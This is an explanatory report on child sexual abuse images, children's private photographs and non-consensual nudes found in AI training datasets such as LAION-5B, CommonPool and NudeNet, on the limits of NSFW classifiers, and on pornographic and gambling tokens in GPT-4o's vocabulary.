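Thiel passed the matching addresses to the Canadian Centre for Child Protection (C3P), a charity that verifies abuse images and has them removed. Its staff confirmed some of the images as abuse, rejected others as false positives, and set aside those where they could not judge the person's age.

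Thiel then compared CLIP vectors to find the entries that most resembled the confirmed ones, which gave him hundreds of thousands of new candidates to send to PhotoDNA. This method made C3P's checking essential, because a misidentified photo, such as Thiel's example of a toaster, would have filled the next round with pictures of kitchen appliances.

Two further checks covered what PhotoDNA could miss. A classifier from Thorn scored pictures that were not on any list, and C3P examined those with the highest scores. NCMEC supplied exact hashes of known CSAM, which Thiel compared with the hashes stored in the dataset. This comparison could identify pictures that were no longer online.

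### What the count includes

The study examined more than 32 million entries, about 0.5% of the dataset, according to The Register's *Study uncovers presence of CSAM in popular AI training dataset* (2023). It found 3,226 suspected instances of CSAM, and outside bodies validated 1,008 of them. The other 2,218 were not all false alarms. Some were probably hash matches for pictures that had since gone offline, so nobody could view them, and in others the person's age was unclear.

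The links led to mainstream social media, blogging services and popular adult video sites, so a crawler could collect them without visiting hidden parts of the internet.

Thiel (2023), in *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*, reports finding "many hundreds" of known images as well as new ones, and considers the total a significant undercount. About 30% of the links he checked were dead. If abuse images had disappeared at the same rate as other images, the 1,008 that remained would imply about 1,440 originally. Thiel expects that they disappeared faster, because charities and police work to have them taken down. Hash lists are also incomplete, and a search that starts from LAION's NSFW scores tends to miss images that the classifier wrongly rated as harmless.

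Thiel told Hendrix that his "gut feeling" was that the true number was two to five times what he had found. He knew the data best, but he did not base this guess on a random sample.

The count also excludes non-consensual intimate images of adults. Thiel said the dataset contains many of these, and that the age of the person shown is often uncertain.

The study covered only LAION's data, as Fortune (2023) pointed out. It did not examine other datasets built from Common Crawl, such as CommonPool, or the private collections of large companies. Thiel suspected that other generative models had the same problem to varying degrees.

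### Withdrawal and re-release

LAION took its datasets down on 19 December 2023, the day before Stanford published the study. In a statement that day, LAION (2023) said that it distributed only links and had filtered out illegal content before release. It also said, after speaking to Hamburg's data protection commissioner, that European law required the abuse data to be deleted immediately.

LAION later complained that it had heard about the findings from Bloomberg one day before publication, although Stanford had known of the problem for weeks. The complaint is reasonable, because security researchers usually warn an organisation before the press, and earlier notice would have let LAION withdraw the links sooner. But LAION could have asked a child-protection charity for help before it released the dataset. Thiel believes this would have allowed it to filter out every known abuse image during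 the crawl.

The datasets were due back in January 2024 but did not return until 30 August. In its announcement of the new version, Re-LAION-5B, LAION (2024) named the Internet Watch Foundation, C3P and the Stanford Internet Observatory as partners. The Internet Watch Foundation and C3P supplied 16.2 million hashes of known abuse images and their web addresses, and Thiel sent more from his study. In early 2023, LAION had computed hashes of the dataset's pictures to stop anyone substituting false ones. It compared the supplied hashes with these, so nobody at LAION had to open a suspect link.

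| Source of the hashes | Matches in LAION-5B |
|---|---|
| C3P | 1,129 |
| Internet Watch Foundation | 18 |
| Thiel's study | 1,714 |
| Total after removing overlaps | 2,236 |

LAION removed all 2,236 links, including the 1,008 that outside bodies had validated. It calls 2,236 a "strict upper bound" and says it refutes claims of many thousands. This goes too far, because the figure does not cover resized copies or images that nobody has reported. It may well be an upper limit on working links to pictures that the partners had listed and LAION's hashes could match.

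LAION also argues that the 1,228 links beyond Thiel's 1,008 are very probably dead, but some may be among the entries that he never scanned. A picture that was offline by 2024 could also still have been online when developers downloaded their training images in 2022, so models may have been trained on it even if new users of the list can no longer download it.

LAION's search covered the whole dataset but recognised only exact copies, while Thiel's could recognise altered copies but covered only a small part of the entries. Both could easily have missed a resized picture that LAION's classifier had rated as harmless. Together, the results make it likely that the original dataset held at least a couple of thousand links to abuse images, but they don't establish an upper limit.

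### Copies and finished models

Deleting only the few thousand illegal links from a public dataset would reveal them to anyone who compared the old and new versions. Thiel had at first hoped simply to take the links out, but this problem changed his mind. LAION instead removed many harmless entries along with the illegal ones. One version of Re-LAION-5B leaves out about 65 million entries, and a stricter version leaves out about 176 million, including most of the sexual content. LAION says that people with an older copy can clean it against the new list without learning which links were illegal.

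LAION urged everyone with the old dataset to delete or update it, but it cannot know who kept a copy or check whether they complied. Thiel told 404 Media that people who had downloaded the pictures as well as the links "absolutely have CSAM" on their drives, unless they had taken extraordinary precautions. The legal position of the list itself is less clear, since laws on possession concern pictures and LAION distributed links.

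Cleaning the dataset also does not change models already trained on it. The surest remedy is to retrain the model without the illegal images, but Kale and colleagues note that this can be prohibitively expensive, and that the person who discovers the problem often has no control over the model. Researchers have developed cheaper "unlearning" methods, which adjust a trained model to stop it from producing a chosen concept. According to Kale and colleagues, these methods give only probabilistic guarantees, and determined users can get around them.

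Thiel thought that most of the harm lay in the models. He estimated that people had built thousands of models on Stable Diffusion 1.5, many of them to produce explicit pictures. He told Fortune (2023) that legitimate platforms could stop offering such versions for download, particularly those without safeguards. In response to the study, Stability AI said that it had trained its own models on a filtered part of LAION-5B and that another company, Runway, had released version 1.5. It did not tell The Register whether the filtered part had contained CSAM.

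### Ordinary family photographs

In June 2024, while LAION was still cleaning the dataset, Human Rights Watch (2024) reported that LAION-5B also contained links to personal photographs of Brazilian children. Its researcher Hye Jung Han found 170 such photographs, of births, birthday parties and school events. Some captions or URLs gave a child's name, and other details often made the child easy to trace. The information with one photograph included the names of two sisters and the hospital where the younger was born.

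Han had reviewed fewer than 5,850 entries, less than 0.0001% of the dataset. Human Rights Watch does not present these entries as a random sample, so the number of photographs found in them cannot be used to estimate the total, but there must be many more. A month later, Human Rights Watch's *Australia* (2024) added 190 photographs of Australian children. One was a frame from a video that its maker had set to "unlisted" on YouTube to keep it out of search results.

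None of these pictures showed abuse, so even a perfect scan for CSAM would have left them all in the dataset. The objection to them is about consent and privacy. A parent who posts a birthday picture on a family blog expects a few relatives to see it, and a two-year-old is too young to consent. Han told Fortune (2024) that Brazilian law forbids processing a child's personal data without a guardian's consent. Human Rights Watch still considers the law too weak as written, and wants Brazil to ban the scraping of children's data into AI systems outright.

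LAION confirmed that its dataset listed the photographs and promised to remove them. It also argued that taking pictures off the public web was the best protection, and that children and their guardians were responsible for doing so. Removing a picture at its source stops later downloads through the dataset. But many of these photographs were hard to find through a search engine, and parents had no reason to suspect that a German non-profit had listed them. By then, developers had already trained models on the data.

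LAION says that Human Rights Watch eventually sent it 399 links. It judged that only some contained private information, but it removed all that matched. Human Rights Watch's *720 Australian and Brazilian Children Better Protected from AI Misuse* (2024) confirmed that the photographs were no longer in the new release. The higher number, 720, is a count of children, and one photograph can show several.

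Human Rights Watch also argues that training on these photographs helps models produce sexual deepfakes of children. This is true of children's photographs in general, but the argument is much weaker for any one child's photographs. At least 85 Brazilian girls reported that classmates had made sexual deepfakes of them. The classmates used pictures from the girls' social media profiles, so they did not need the girls to be in LAION-5B. Removing a few hundred photographs protects the privacy of the children in them but makes almost no difference to what a model can generate.

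### How much a thousand images matter

The 1,008 validated images were about one in 5.8 million entries. They may have had almost no effect on models' general ability to produce CSAM, because the same dataset held some 175 million pictures tagged as sexual and a vast number of ordinary pictures of children, and a model can combine the two. Thiel accepts that the abuse images do not necessarily change a model's output drastically beyond what this combination allows, but he thinks they probably have some influence, which researchers cannot lawfully test.

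A small share is still poor evidence that a model learned nothing from the pictures. In *How Many Van Goghs Does It Take to Van Gogh?*, Verma, Rassin and colleagues (2024) studied how many pictures of a person Stable Diffusion needs to imitate their face. They define the imitation threshold as the smallest number of training pictures of someone that lets a model produce a recognisable likeness when a user asks for that person by name.

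Measuring this directly would mean training a series of models, which the researchers estimated would cost about $10 million for a single subject. Instead, they used existing models to compare people who appear in the training data different numbers of times. For 400 celebrities and 400 politicians, they estimated the number of training pictures, generated 1,000 new pictures of each person, and used face-recognition software to score the resemblance. They then ranked the people by number of training pictures and looked for the point at which the scores jumped.

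For Stable Diffusion 1.5, the estimated threshold was 364 pictures for celebrities and 234 for politicians. For version 2.1, it was 527 and 369. When 15 volunteers rated pictures of 40 celebrities, their judgements agreed with the threshold 82.5% of the time.

Version 1.5 was trained on about 2.3 billion English-captioned pictures, so 364 pictures are about one in 6.3 million. That is slightly less than the validated abuse images' share of LAION-5B. If all 1,008 of those images had shown the same child, and the captions had used the same name for that child, a model could plausibly have learned the child's face.

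The images presumably showed many different children. The number of images of each child matters here, but no published count gives it. There are reasons to expect that some victims appear far more often than others. The study found several copies of some images, and Thiel warned that the repetition reinforces "images of specific victims". Duplicates are also common across the whole dataset. *Into the LAIONs Den* (2023) cites a finding that nearly 30% of the English-language pairs are duplicates. Abuse images that have circulated for years are likely to have more copies online than recent ones, and are more likely to be on a hash list.

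The comparison with celebrities has limits. Verma and colleagues studied people named in captions, but captions on abuse images seldom name the child, so a user could not normally request a victim by name. A hundred copies of one picture also teach a model less about a face than a hundred different pictures would, but they make the model more likely to reproduce that picture closely, which is arguably worse when the picture shows abuse. Having few copies does not rule this out, because models sometimes memorise pictures that appear only once in the training data.

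Offenders can also create new images of a known victim without relying on the original training data. Kale and colleagues report that offenders adapt existing models using abuse images they already have. For a victim targeted this way, it may make little difference whether LAION-5B included her pictures. This weakens the claim that the dataset caused such images, and it is a reason to examine the open models that people can adapt.

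The victims' main objection is to the copying of their pictures, whatever its measured effect. Dan Sexton, chief technology officer of the Internet Watch Foundation, told 404 Media that for an abused child whose pictures have circulated, getting them excluded from anywhere on the internet, including datasets, is "massive". Each developer who downloaded the pictures in LAION-5B made another copy of that child's abuse. Adding billions of harmless images to the dataset would have reduced the proportion of abuse images, but not the number each developer copied.

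## What automated filters miss: CommonPool and NudeNet

Hash lists cover only pictures that somebody has already reported and checked. To find other sexual material in a corpus, dataset builders use NSFW classifiers, which can score pictures nobody has assessed. The makers of CommonPool, a successor to LAION-5B that is more than twice as large, ran one on every picture and discarded those that scored too high. A 2024 audit found explicit captions in what remained, and many pictures from sites that host pornography or other NSFW content.

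Classifiers also learn from examples. In 2025 the Canadian Centre for Child Protection (C3P) found images of abused children in NudeNet, a dataset that researchers had used for years to build nudity detectors.

### How a classifier scores a picture

*DataComp* (2023), the paper that introduced CommonPool, describes the dataset's image filter. CLIP, the model LAION used to match pictures with captions, turns each picture into a list of numbers. A small neural network turns that list into a score between 0 and 1, and the software discards the picture if the score is above 0.1.

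The network's training set contained 682,000 labelled pictures, split roughly equally between safe and NSFW. The network correctly classified 97.4% of the pictures held back for testing, compared with 96.1% for LAION's original classifier.

Even a low error rate produces many mistakes across billions of web pictures, most of which are harmless. Google's explicit-content detector flagged 3.5% of a random sample of candidate pictures for CommonPool. If that was the true share, and the classifier was wrong about 2.6% of both sexual and harmless pictures, it would miss about 15 million sexual pictures and wrongly discard about 420 million harmless ones among the 16.8 billion that CommonPool's makers downloaded.

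Lowering the classifier's threshold catches more explicit pictures but also flags more harmless ones. The DataComp team tried three settings on 40,000 random pictures. The classifier flagged 7.2% of them at a threshold of 0.3, 9.1% at 0.2 and 14.4% at 0.1. The team chose 0.1 because it caught most of what Google's tool flagged as explicit. But Google's tool flagged only 3.5% of the pictures, so at least three-quarters of those the classifier flagged at 0.1 were pictures Google's tool had not flagged. Google's tool makes mistakes too, but many of these pictures were probably harmless.

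The DataComp team ran the captions through a separate filter, Detoxify, a language model that scores text for insults, threats, obscenity and sexual content. On a million captions, lowering the threshold from 0.1 to 0.01 raised the share flagged as obscene from 0.8% to 33.4%. The team found the stricter setting hardly usable and kept 0.1, acknowledging that some NSFW captions still passed. Detoxify had trouble with innuendo, acronyms and languages other than English, all of which are common in captions on pornography sites.

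*MONET* ran three detectors over its pictures and plotted the scores. The content shaded gradually from clearly safe to explicit, with no natural gap at which to put a threshold. *MONET* set its own detector's threshold by hand, low enough that the pictures just beyond it were only mildly unsafe.

The right threshold also depends on its purpose. *GEM* (2026), which presents a method for making image generators forget a concept, used a NudeNet threshold of 0.6 to count nudity in its results but 0.2 to decide which pictures to censor in the paper itself. Censoring a harmless illustration does little harm, but counting a harmless picture as nudity distorts the result. *Haste Makes Waste?* (2026) used 0.2 for counting, and *Example-Based Spatial Guidance for Training-Free Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2026) used 0.8 because NudeNet flagged too many harmless pictures at lower settings.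 A reader could easily mistake the nudity rates in these three papers, which appeared within six months of one another, for comparable figures.

### What the errors look like

*DiffusionDB* (2022), which presents a collection of AI-generated pictures and the prompts that produced them, tested an existing classifier on 5,000 hand-labelled pictures. By the paper's definition of sexual content, the classifier flagged 97% of the sexual pictures (its recall), but only about 32% of the pictures it flagged were sexual (its precision).

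In *An Art-centric perspective on AI-based content moderation of nudity*, Riccio, Curto and colleagues (2024) tested three freely available classifiers on 143 contemporary artworks that social networks had censored, 3,173 nudes from the online collection WikiArt and 3,043 pornographic pictures from Reddit. An artists' campaign provided the censored works. The researchers treated all the art as safe.

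| Classifier | Censored art flagged | WikiArt nudes flagged | Pornography flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| NudeNet | 34.7% | 8.0% | 95.8% |
| OpenNSFW2 | 47.9% | 35.8% | 94.7% |
| Private Detector | 21.5% | 7.4% | 72.2% |

Private Detector, developed by the dating app Bumble, flagged the least art, but it also missed more than a quarter of the pornography. Riccio and colleagues conclude that it was more permissive about nudity and no better at telling art from pornography. OpenNSFW2 flagged far more art than NudeNet without catching any more pornography, so some classifiers are worse for this purpose whatever the threshold. NudeNet and Private Detector also flagged paintings of naked women more often than paintings of naked men.

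Published scores do not show which classifier is best, because they change with the test. Google reported that its moderation model, ShieldGemma-2, had an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 64.2% on a set of sexual images. *KidsNanny* (2026), a paper on a rival system, reports 76.7% for the same model and suggests that the threshold, the wording of the instructions or the choice of test images could explain the difference.

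The classifier learned from labels that described only how explicit a picture was, so neither improving it nor setting a stricter threshold helps determine the age or consent of the people pictured.

### The audit of CommonPool

CommonPool came out in April 2023 for a competition in which research teams select the best training set from the same pool. Its makers took picture links and alt-text from Common Crawl snapshots of 2014 to 2022. Of the 16.8 billion pairs they could download, 13.1 billion passed all the filters, and they released 12.8 billion. One filter removed copies of pictures reserved for testing models, about 2.8% of the downloads. The NSFW filters therefore removed roughly 19%, or more than 3 billion pairs.

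*Who's in and who's out?* examined what was left. It mainly audited a later step that uses CLIP to check how well captions match their images, as LAION also did. DataComp's version keeps the 30% of pairs that match best. DataComp's makers treat this as a quality filter and used it as one step in building their training set, DataComp-1B, from the pool. The auditors wanted to know which groups of people and which kinds of website the filter favoured, and while investigating this they also found pornography sites.

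The auditors chose 100,000 of CommonPool's websites at random and looked up each one's subject category in a database run by the internet company Cloudflare. Cloudflare had categories for 94,428 of them, and these sites supplied about 400,000 of the dataset's picture-caption pairs. They counted the pairs from sites in Cloudflare's NSFW categories, then read their captions and marked the sexually explicit ones.

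| | Pairs in the sample | Share of the sample | Scaled to 12.8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| From sites classed as NSFW | 4,104 | 1.03% | about 130 million |
| Of these, kept by the quality filter | 1,038 | 0.26% | about 33 million |
| With a sexually explicit caption | 211 | 0.05% | about 6.8 million |
| Of these, kept by the quality filter | 11 | 0.003% | about 350,000 |

All 4,104 pairs had already passed both NSFW filters. The quality filter then kept about a quarter of them, a little below the 30% it keeps overall. This is as expected, since it measures only how well a caption fits its image.

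The audit's 95% confidence interval for the first estimate, 129 to 130 million, is too narrow. Even if the 400,000 pairs were independent, the usual calculation would give a margin of about 4 million either way. They were not independent, because the auditors sampled whole websites and a single large site can contribute many pairs. The estimate of about 1% is still good enough to show the scale.

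A more serious limitation is that Cloudflare classified the websites, and nobody checked the individual pictures. The picture in a pair from a pornography site might be a logo, an advertisement or a portrait of a clothed performer. The auditors also merged several of Cloudflare's categories into "NSFW", including violence, weapons and extremism as well as pornography and nudity, so a gun shop's product photographs could be among the 130 million. The count also leaves out every sexual picture on a blog, a forum or a general image host. It is therefore neither an estimate of how many pornographic pictures CommonPool contains nor a reliable minimum.

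The captions are firmer evidence because people read them. About 5% of the captions from NSFW sites were explicit, and Detoxify should have caught them. The auditors estimate that there are 6.3 to 7.2 million such captions, which they consider a substantial undercount because they examined only English text from these sites. An explicit caption makes it much more likely that its picture is explicit, but doesn't prove it. Five of the captions also contained words suggesting that the person shown was young. The auditors decided not to look at those pictures, which was prudent given the law on possession, so the audit did not establish what they show.

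*From Pixels to Prose* (Singla, Yue and colleagues, 2024) describes a check of part of CommonPool for known abuse images. The researchers took more than 6 million pictures from CommonPool for a new dataset with longer captions, ran them through PhotoDNA and removed 92 matches. They think these were probably false positives because Google's Gemini, which wrote the new captions and blocks material harmful to children, had not flagged them. This is weak evidence, because C3P's analysts had to examine the matches from LAION-5B to tell the real ones from the false, and a general-purpose safety filter can't replace that review. The 92 matches therefore don't settle whether CommonPool links to abuse images.

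### Who might have used it

*A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (Hong, Hutson and colleagues, 2025) reports 2.2 million downloads of the DataComp datasets, which include CommonPool and smaller selections from it. This is not a count of people, and automated systems may account for many of the downloads. The makers intended CommonPool for academic research and did not support using it for deployed models, but they released the list of links under a licence that permits commercial use. Companies seldom disclose their training data, so it is unclear whether any popular product was trained on CommonPool.

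CommonPool's download software gives people in the pictures limited protection by blurring faces by default. Its detector found all the visible faces in about 91% of test pictures that had any, but Hong and colleagues estimate that it misses at least 100 million pictures with real faces in the full dataset. Users can also turn the blurring off. If a face in a leaked intimate picture isn't blurred, anyone who downloads the picture may be able to recognise the person in it.

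She can ask for removal through a search tool connected to the site that distributes the list, but she must first suspect that the list includes her picture and then find the picture among 12.8 billion others.

The 2024 audit proposed dropping every pair from a site that Cloudflare classes as NSFW, which a dataset builder could do using only the web addresses. This would remove an obvious source of pornography while discarding about 1% of the data. It would miss leaked subscription work on ordinary forums and remove harmless pages from the listed sites. But since a website's category and a picture's score are different kinds of evidence, using both should catch more than just lowering the score threshold.

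### Abuse images in NudeNet

NudeNet is the name of both a dataset and a family of nudity detectors. The dataset contained more than 700,000 pictures from social media, image hosts and adult pornography sites. *State-of-the-Art in Nudity Classification* (2023), which used the dataset to compare detectors, lists its labels as safe, sexy and nude. None of them records age, so a child sexual abuse image labelled "nude" would be correctly labelled under this scheme, and a detector trained on it would learn to recognise nudity as its makers intended.

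The dataset had been available to download since June 2019, according to 404 Media's *AI Dataset for Detecting Nudity Contained Child Sexual Abuse Images*. In October 2025 the Canadian Centre for Child Protection (C3P) announced the results of a search that combined image matching with manual review. Its *Child sexual abuse and exploitation images identified in dataset* reports nearly 680 images that C3P knew or suspected to be sexual abuse or exploitation material, or other harmful material of minors. More than 120 of them showed identified or known victims, including Canadian and American survivors.

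The two figures should not be combined, because the larger one includes suspected cases and a broader category of harmful images, while the smaller one concerns children whose abuse C3P or others had already documented. Both are probably undercounts, because the charity did not search for abuse images it didn't already know about.

Even the smaller figure is about one picture in 5,800, compared with one in 5.8 million for the validated images in LAION-5B. The searches differed too much for an exact comparison, but known abuse images were evidently far more concentrated in NudeNet. This is not surprising, because its makers looked for nude pictures on sites where anyone could upload them. People who obtained NudeNet also received the pictures, not just links.

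Lloyd Richardson, C3P's director of technology, called the appearance of known abuse material in such datasets "largely preventable". He is probably right for a collection of this size, since checking 700,000 pictures would take about 39 hours at the default speed Thiel recalled for PhotoDNA. Hash lists were shorter in 2019, and whoever made the dataset would have needed access to the service, but anyone who redistributed it later could have asked a charity to check it.

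After C3P sent a removal notice, the images it had identified were no longer available on the website that hosted the dataset. According to the AI Incident Database, a public register of harms involving AI, the dataset itself was taken down. Researchers who had downloaded it earlier may still have the images.

It is unknown how many researchers used the NudeNet dataset. The Canadian Centre for Child Protection (C3P) found more than 250 academic works that cited NudeNet, used the dataset or used a classifier trained on it. C3P examined 50 of them and found that 13 had used the dataset and 29 had relied on the classifier. It does not describe the 50 as a random selection, so these proportions may not hold for the rest. Researchers who used only the classifier never received the pictures in the dataset.

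It may matter less to the victims. Researchers still use NudeNet's detectors, including in the 2026 papers with thresholds of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.8. Those papers aim to stop image generators from producing nudity, and a familiar detector makes their results easier to compare with earlier work. But this also means that safety research keeps using, as a standard tool, software developed with examples that included pictures of abused children.

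### Other collections of nude pictures

The question of consent came up well before the C3P report. The blog post *nudity detection in ai why diverse data sets matter* (2018) looked at an older set of nude pictures for testing detectors, all of them of women. Some looked professional and others looked like stolen selfies, and the set did not include their sources. The author asked whether the women knew researchers were using their intimate photographs, and whether they could withdraw.

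Two years later, *Large image datasets* reported pornographic pictures in ImageNet, the collection used to train a generation of image classifiers to recognise objects. Some were voyeuristic pictures of people on beaches, and others came from settings where the people had plainly not consented. The makers of nudity datasets had more reason to ask for consent than ImageNet's makers, who were not trying to collect nudity.

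Cintaqia and colleagues found no discussion of consent in the 153 papers they reviewed. Almost two-thirds of the papers created a new dataset, and a fifth of those named no source for their pictures. Others took pictures from Reddit, Google or the anonymous forum 4chan. Some researchers deliberately collected pictures from Reddit communities, since banned, that were devoted to abusive content. A few used search terms so broad that they could have brought in pictures of minors.

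The papers then spread the pictures further. More than half printed nude pictures as examples, sometimes with faces visible, and five made their datasets public. About a quarter described people labelling the pictures by hand, but described no measures to stop those workers from keeping copies. A leaked picture on Reddit could end up in a conference paper, which is much harder to remove than a post.

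Collections of this sort are common even in work on child protection. In *Sensitive Image Classification by Vision Transformers* (2024), He, Wilson and colleagues wanted better tools for sorting child abuse images. The team came from Monash University and a laboratory it shares with the Australian Federal Police. They built a stand-in dataset rather than work on abuse images directly, taking about 7,000 pornographic pictures, 1,600 suggestive ones and 10,000 harmless ones from Reddit, ImageNet and an earlier public set. They acknowledge the ethical problem of reusing scraped sexual pictures and say they do not condone the practice more broadly, but did it to make their results comparable with other work.

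He and colleagues also list the collections available to such researchers. One, LSPD, contains pornography taken from adult websites, with the sexual organs marked in more than 50,000 pictures. Another, Pornography-2M, contains over 1.1 million pictures of adults, though its makers do not offer it for general use. Using the same datasets makes results comparable, which is a scientific benefit, but it also gives each new team a reason to reuse a questionable dataset.

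A researcher cannot assume that material from Reddit is consensual just because the site requires it and moderators enforce the rule. *Understanding the Complexities of Responsibly Sharing NSFW Content Online* (Jangra, Almahmoud and colleagues, 2025) examined 15 large adult communities where these safeguards should be strongest, because they restrict who can post or comment, often through a list of approved users. In five of them, the team searched for words associated with leaks, hidden cameras and similar abuse, and found 3,718 posts. Three people read each post, and at least two of them judged 298 to involve sharing without consent.

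The 8% is a share of posts chosen because they looked suspicious, so it doesn't measure the rate among posts in general. The readers also judged only the text, not the pictures, and the text may have been fantasy or boasting. Still, a scraper collecting from those communities would have taken these posts too. Many other posts advertised accounts on OnlyFans and similar sites, so the scraper would probably have collected creators' promotional pictures as well.

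### Building detectors without taking pictures

Platforms need nudity detectors to find intimate images that people post without consent, and police need classifiers to sort seized files so that officers view fewer of them. Both need examples, at least for testing. Arya and Redmiles (2024), who worked on the review of 153 papers, conceded in a presentation that "There is not a better solution right now", but said that researchers could work more carefully.

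*Child Sexual Abuse Datasets*, a systematic review, describes how legal restrictions on access to child abuse images leave researchers to rely on either collections assembled by law enforcement or substitutes from related fields. A team can develop its software on harmless pictures and have police run it on the real ones. This keeps the real pictures with people who may lawfully hold them, but makes the results difficult for outsiders to check. The substitute may also be scraped adult pornography, as it was for the Monash team, which protects children at the expense of adults who did not consent either.

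Verified partners can help with ordinary datasets too. The Canadian Centre for Child Protection wants anyone who distributes or uses a training set to take steps to keep abuse images out of it, if necessary by working with an organisation that can verify them. It also wants distributors to give users a way to report what they find. Verification would have caught the images of known victims in NudeNet, but it would do little for adults pictured without their consent, because no comparable body holds a list of verified images of them.

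Ethics review could cover adults as well. *Large image datasets* called for mandatory review of large collections in 2020, and C3P now asks university ethics boards to find out where a project's data came from before approving it. Such boards exist, but Cintaqia and colleagues found that researchers handled nude pictures almost exactly as they handled any other data. Most papers did not mention protection against leaks or plans for deletion. In the Reddit study, the researchers took more care. They obtained ethics approval, removed all the images before reading the posts, and reported suspected abuse to a victims' organisation and, on its advice, to the police. Elsewhere, Cintaqia and colleagues call on the conferences and journals that publish such work to act. Publishers may have more influence than university boards, since they can also refuse papers from companies and independent researchers.

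Licensing pictures is the most direct way to address consent. The data company Defined.ai sells a collection called *Sensitive Images and Videos* for training nudity detectors. It says it gathered the collection with fair pay and full consent and removed personal information. A buyer would want to check these claims against contracts and proof of age, which can be requested from a seller but not from an anonymous forum.

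Synthetic pictures show people who do not exist, but a generator that can draw a convincing naked body has usually been trained on pictures of real ones, so the question of consent still applies to the generator's training data. Synthetic abuse images would also be illegal in the United States.

Some detectors are built on CLIP, an existing model, so their developers don't have to collect more nude pictures. *Hyperbolic Safety-Aware Vision-Language Models* (2025) describes one that served as the safety checker for Stable Diffusion. It uses CLIP to compare a picture with 17 short phrases for NSFW concepts, and flags the picture if it is close enough to one of them. Riccio and colleagues also used CLIP, with text as well as images, and found that it separated art from pornography better than the three classifiers they had tested. OpenAI trained CLIP on 400 million captioned web pictures that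 it has never released, and some were very probably nudes whose subjects did not agree to this use.

It would still need pictures to test the result, though far fewer than NudeNet contained. Riccio and colleagues tested on about 3,000 pornographic pictures, the KidsNanny team used 1,054 images in total, and the hyperbolic model was tested on 442. Most universities might not be able to afford to pay adults for 700,000 pictures, but a well-funded laboratory, or several sharing the cost, should be able to pay for a few thousand with signed consent and proof of age.

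## Sexual text in language-model data

OpenAI has not published the training text for GPT-4o, which it released in May 2024. But anyone can download the model's vocabulary, a list of about 200,000 strings of characters. Within days of the release, Chinese speakers had found many phrases from pornography and gambling sites in the vocabulary. Language Log's *OpenAI's Chinese problem* (2024) quotes the journalist Zeyi Yang, who reported that more than 90 of the 100 longest Chinese entries came from spam websites.

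### How a vocabulary records the text behind it

A language model processes text as tokens, which may be single characters, parts of words, whole words or, in Chinese, whole phrases. The software that cuts text into tokens is called a tokenizer. Most developers build one by byte-pair encoding (BPE), originally a method of compressing files. *Data Mixture Inference* (2024) describes the steps:

1. The software splits a large sample of text into words, usually at the spaces, and each word into its smallest units.
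2. It counts how often each pair of neighbouring units occurs.
3. It merges the most frequent pair everywhere in the text, for example "th" and "e" into "the", and adds the result to the vocabulary.
4. It counts again and repeats the merging until the vocabulary has reached the size the developer wants.

Common strings merge early and get low numbers in the list. Chinese has no spaces between words, so the software can merge a whole phrase into one token if the phrase occurs often enough. A long Chinese token is therefore good evidence that the sample contained that phrase many times.

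### Polluted tokens in GPT-4o

The most detailed study of these phrases is *Speculating LLMs' Chinese Training Data Pollution from Their Tokens*, published in August 2025 by Zhang, Wang and colleagues at Tsinghua University and the Chinese company Ant Group. It defines a polluted token as a Chinese token with "undesirable, uncommon, or useless" content by the standards of mainstream Chinese. It sorts these tokens into adult content, online gambling, unofficial online games, online video and anomalous phrases. The definition includes non-sexual phrases such as "watch online".

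Many of the sexual tokens look harmless. One means "green grass" but is also the name of a pornographic app. Twelve Chinese speakers, six of them experts with doctorates, labelled the tokens and searched the web when unsure. If at least three of the first five results were pornographic, they labelled the token as adult content. The team then used these labels to fine-tune a Chinese language model, GLM-4-32B, as a detector. The detector takes a token and its top ten Google results and returns a category.

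GPT-4o's vocabulary has about 1,660 tokens of three or more Chinese characters. Of these, 13.2% concern pornography and 27.7% gambling, so gambling makes up about two-thirds of the study's headline figure of "more than 40%". Zhang and colleagues published a conference version that November with the same table, but its abstract gives 23%. That figure may come from a larger set of 3,920 labelled tokens, of which 912 were polluted in at least one of the five ways.

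The team compared nine vocabularies, which 23 models use between them.

| Vocabulary | Adult | Gambling | All polluted tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, o1, o3, GPT-4.1, GPT-4.5 | 219 (13.2%) | 459 (27.7%) | 773 (46.6%) |
| BLOOM | 8 (0.11%) | 0 | 118 (1.68%) |
| Qwen 2, 2.5 and 3 | 1 (0.02%) | 13 (0.27%) | 48 (1.00%) |
| GLM-4 | 4 (0.05%) | 2 (0.03%) | 19 (0.25%) |
| DeepSeek-V3 and R1 | 6 (0.06%) | 0 | 17 (0.17%) |
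| MiniCPM | 0 | 2 (1.92%) | 6 (5.77%) |
| Llama 3 | 0 | 2 (1.92%) | 6 (5.77%) |
| Gemma 1 and 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 (0.08%) |
| GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

GPT-4o's vocabulary contains far more adult tokens than the others. Some of the few adult tokens in other vocabularies are not pornographic, such as "sex life" and "sexual disease" in DeepSeek's.

A clean vocabulary is weaker evidence than a polluted one. Qwen's developers took an older OpenAI vocabulary and added common Chinese words, so the result is weak evidence of what web pages they trained on. GPT-4's vocabulary probably had too few long Chinese tokens for its score of zero to mean much, though Zhang and colleagues suggest the score may indicate a clean corpus. Llama 3's vocabulary includes some 100,000 tokens from an OpenAI tokenizer of that generation and still has only about 100 long Chinese tokens.

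### From a token's rank to a share of pages

One of GPT-4o's tokens is the five-character Chinese name of a Japanese adult performer. Zhang and colleagues used it to estimate that pages related to her made up about 0.5% of the model's training data.

They relied on Zipf's law, under which a word's frequency is roughly proportional to one over its rank, so the tenth most common word occurs about a tenth as often as the most common. They estimated the frequency of token number *i* in the vocabulary as *F*(*i*) = *e*^*a* × *i*^*b*, which is a straight line when frequency and rank are both plotted on logarithmic scales. To find *a* and *b*, they built tokenizers from open corpora, where they could count every token. They fitted one line through the middle of the points and two more near the upper and lower edges, because tokens of similar rank can differ widely in frequency.

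The performer's name is token number 185,946, from which the method estimates that the name made up 0.000085% of the Chinese text. The team then measured the name's share of the text on Common Crawl pages that contain it. The published figures imply a share of about 0.017%, or one part in 5,900. Dividing the first percentage by the second gives the 0.5% estimate.

To check the estimate, the team mixed pages about the performer into the Pile, an open and mostly English corpus, at a share of 0.5% and built a new tokenizer from the mix. Her name was number 181,497 in the new tokenizer's list, close to its position in GPT-4o's, and three fragments of it were also near their GPT-4o positions. Larger or smaller shares gave clearly different positions.

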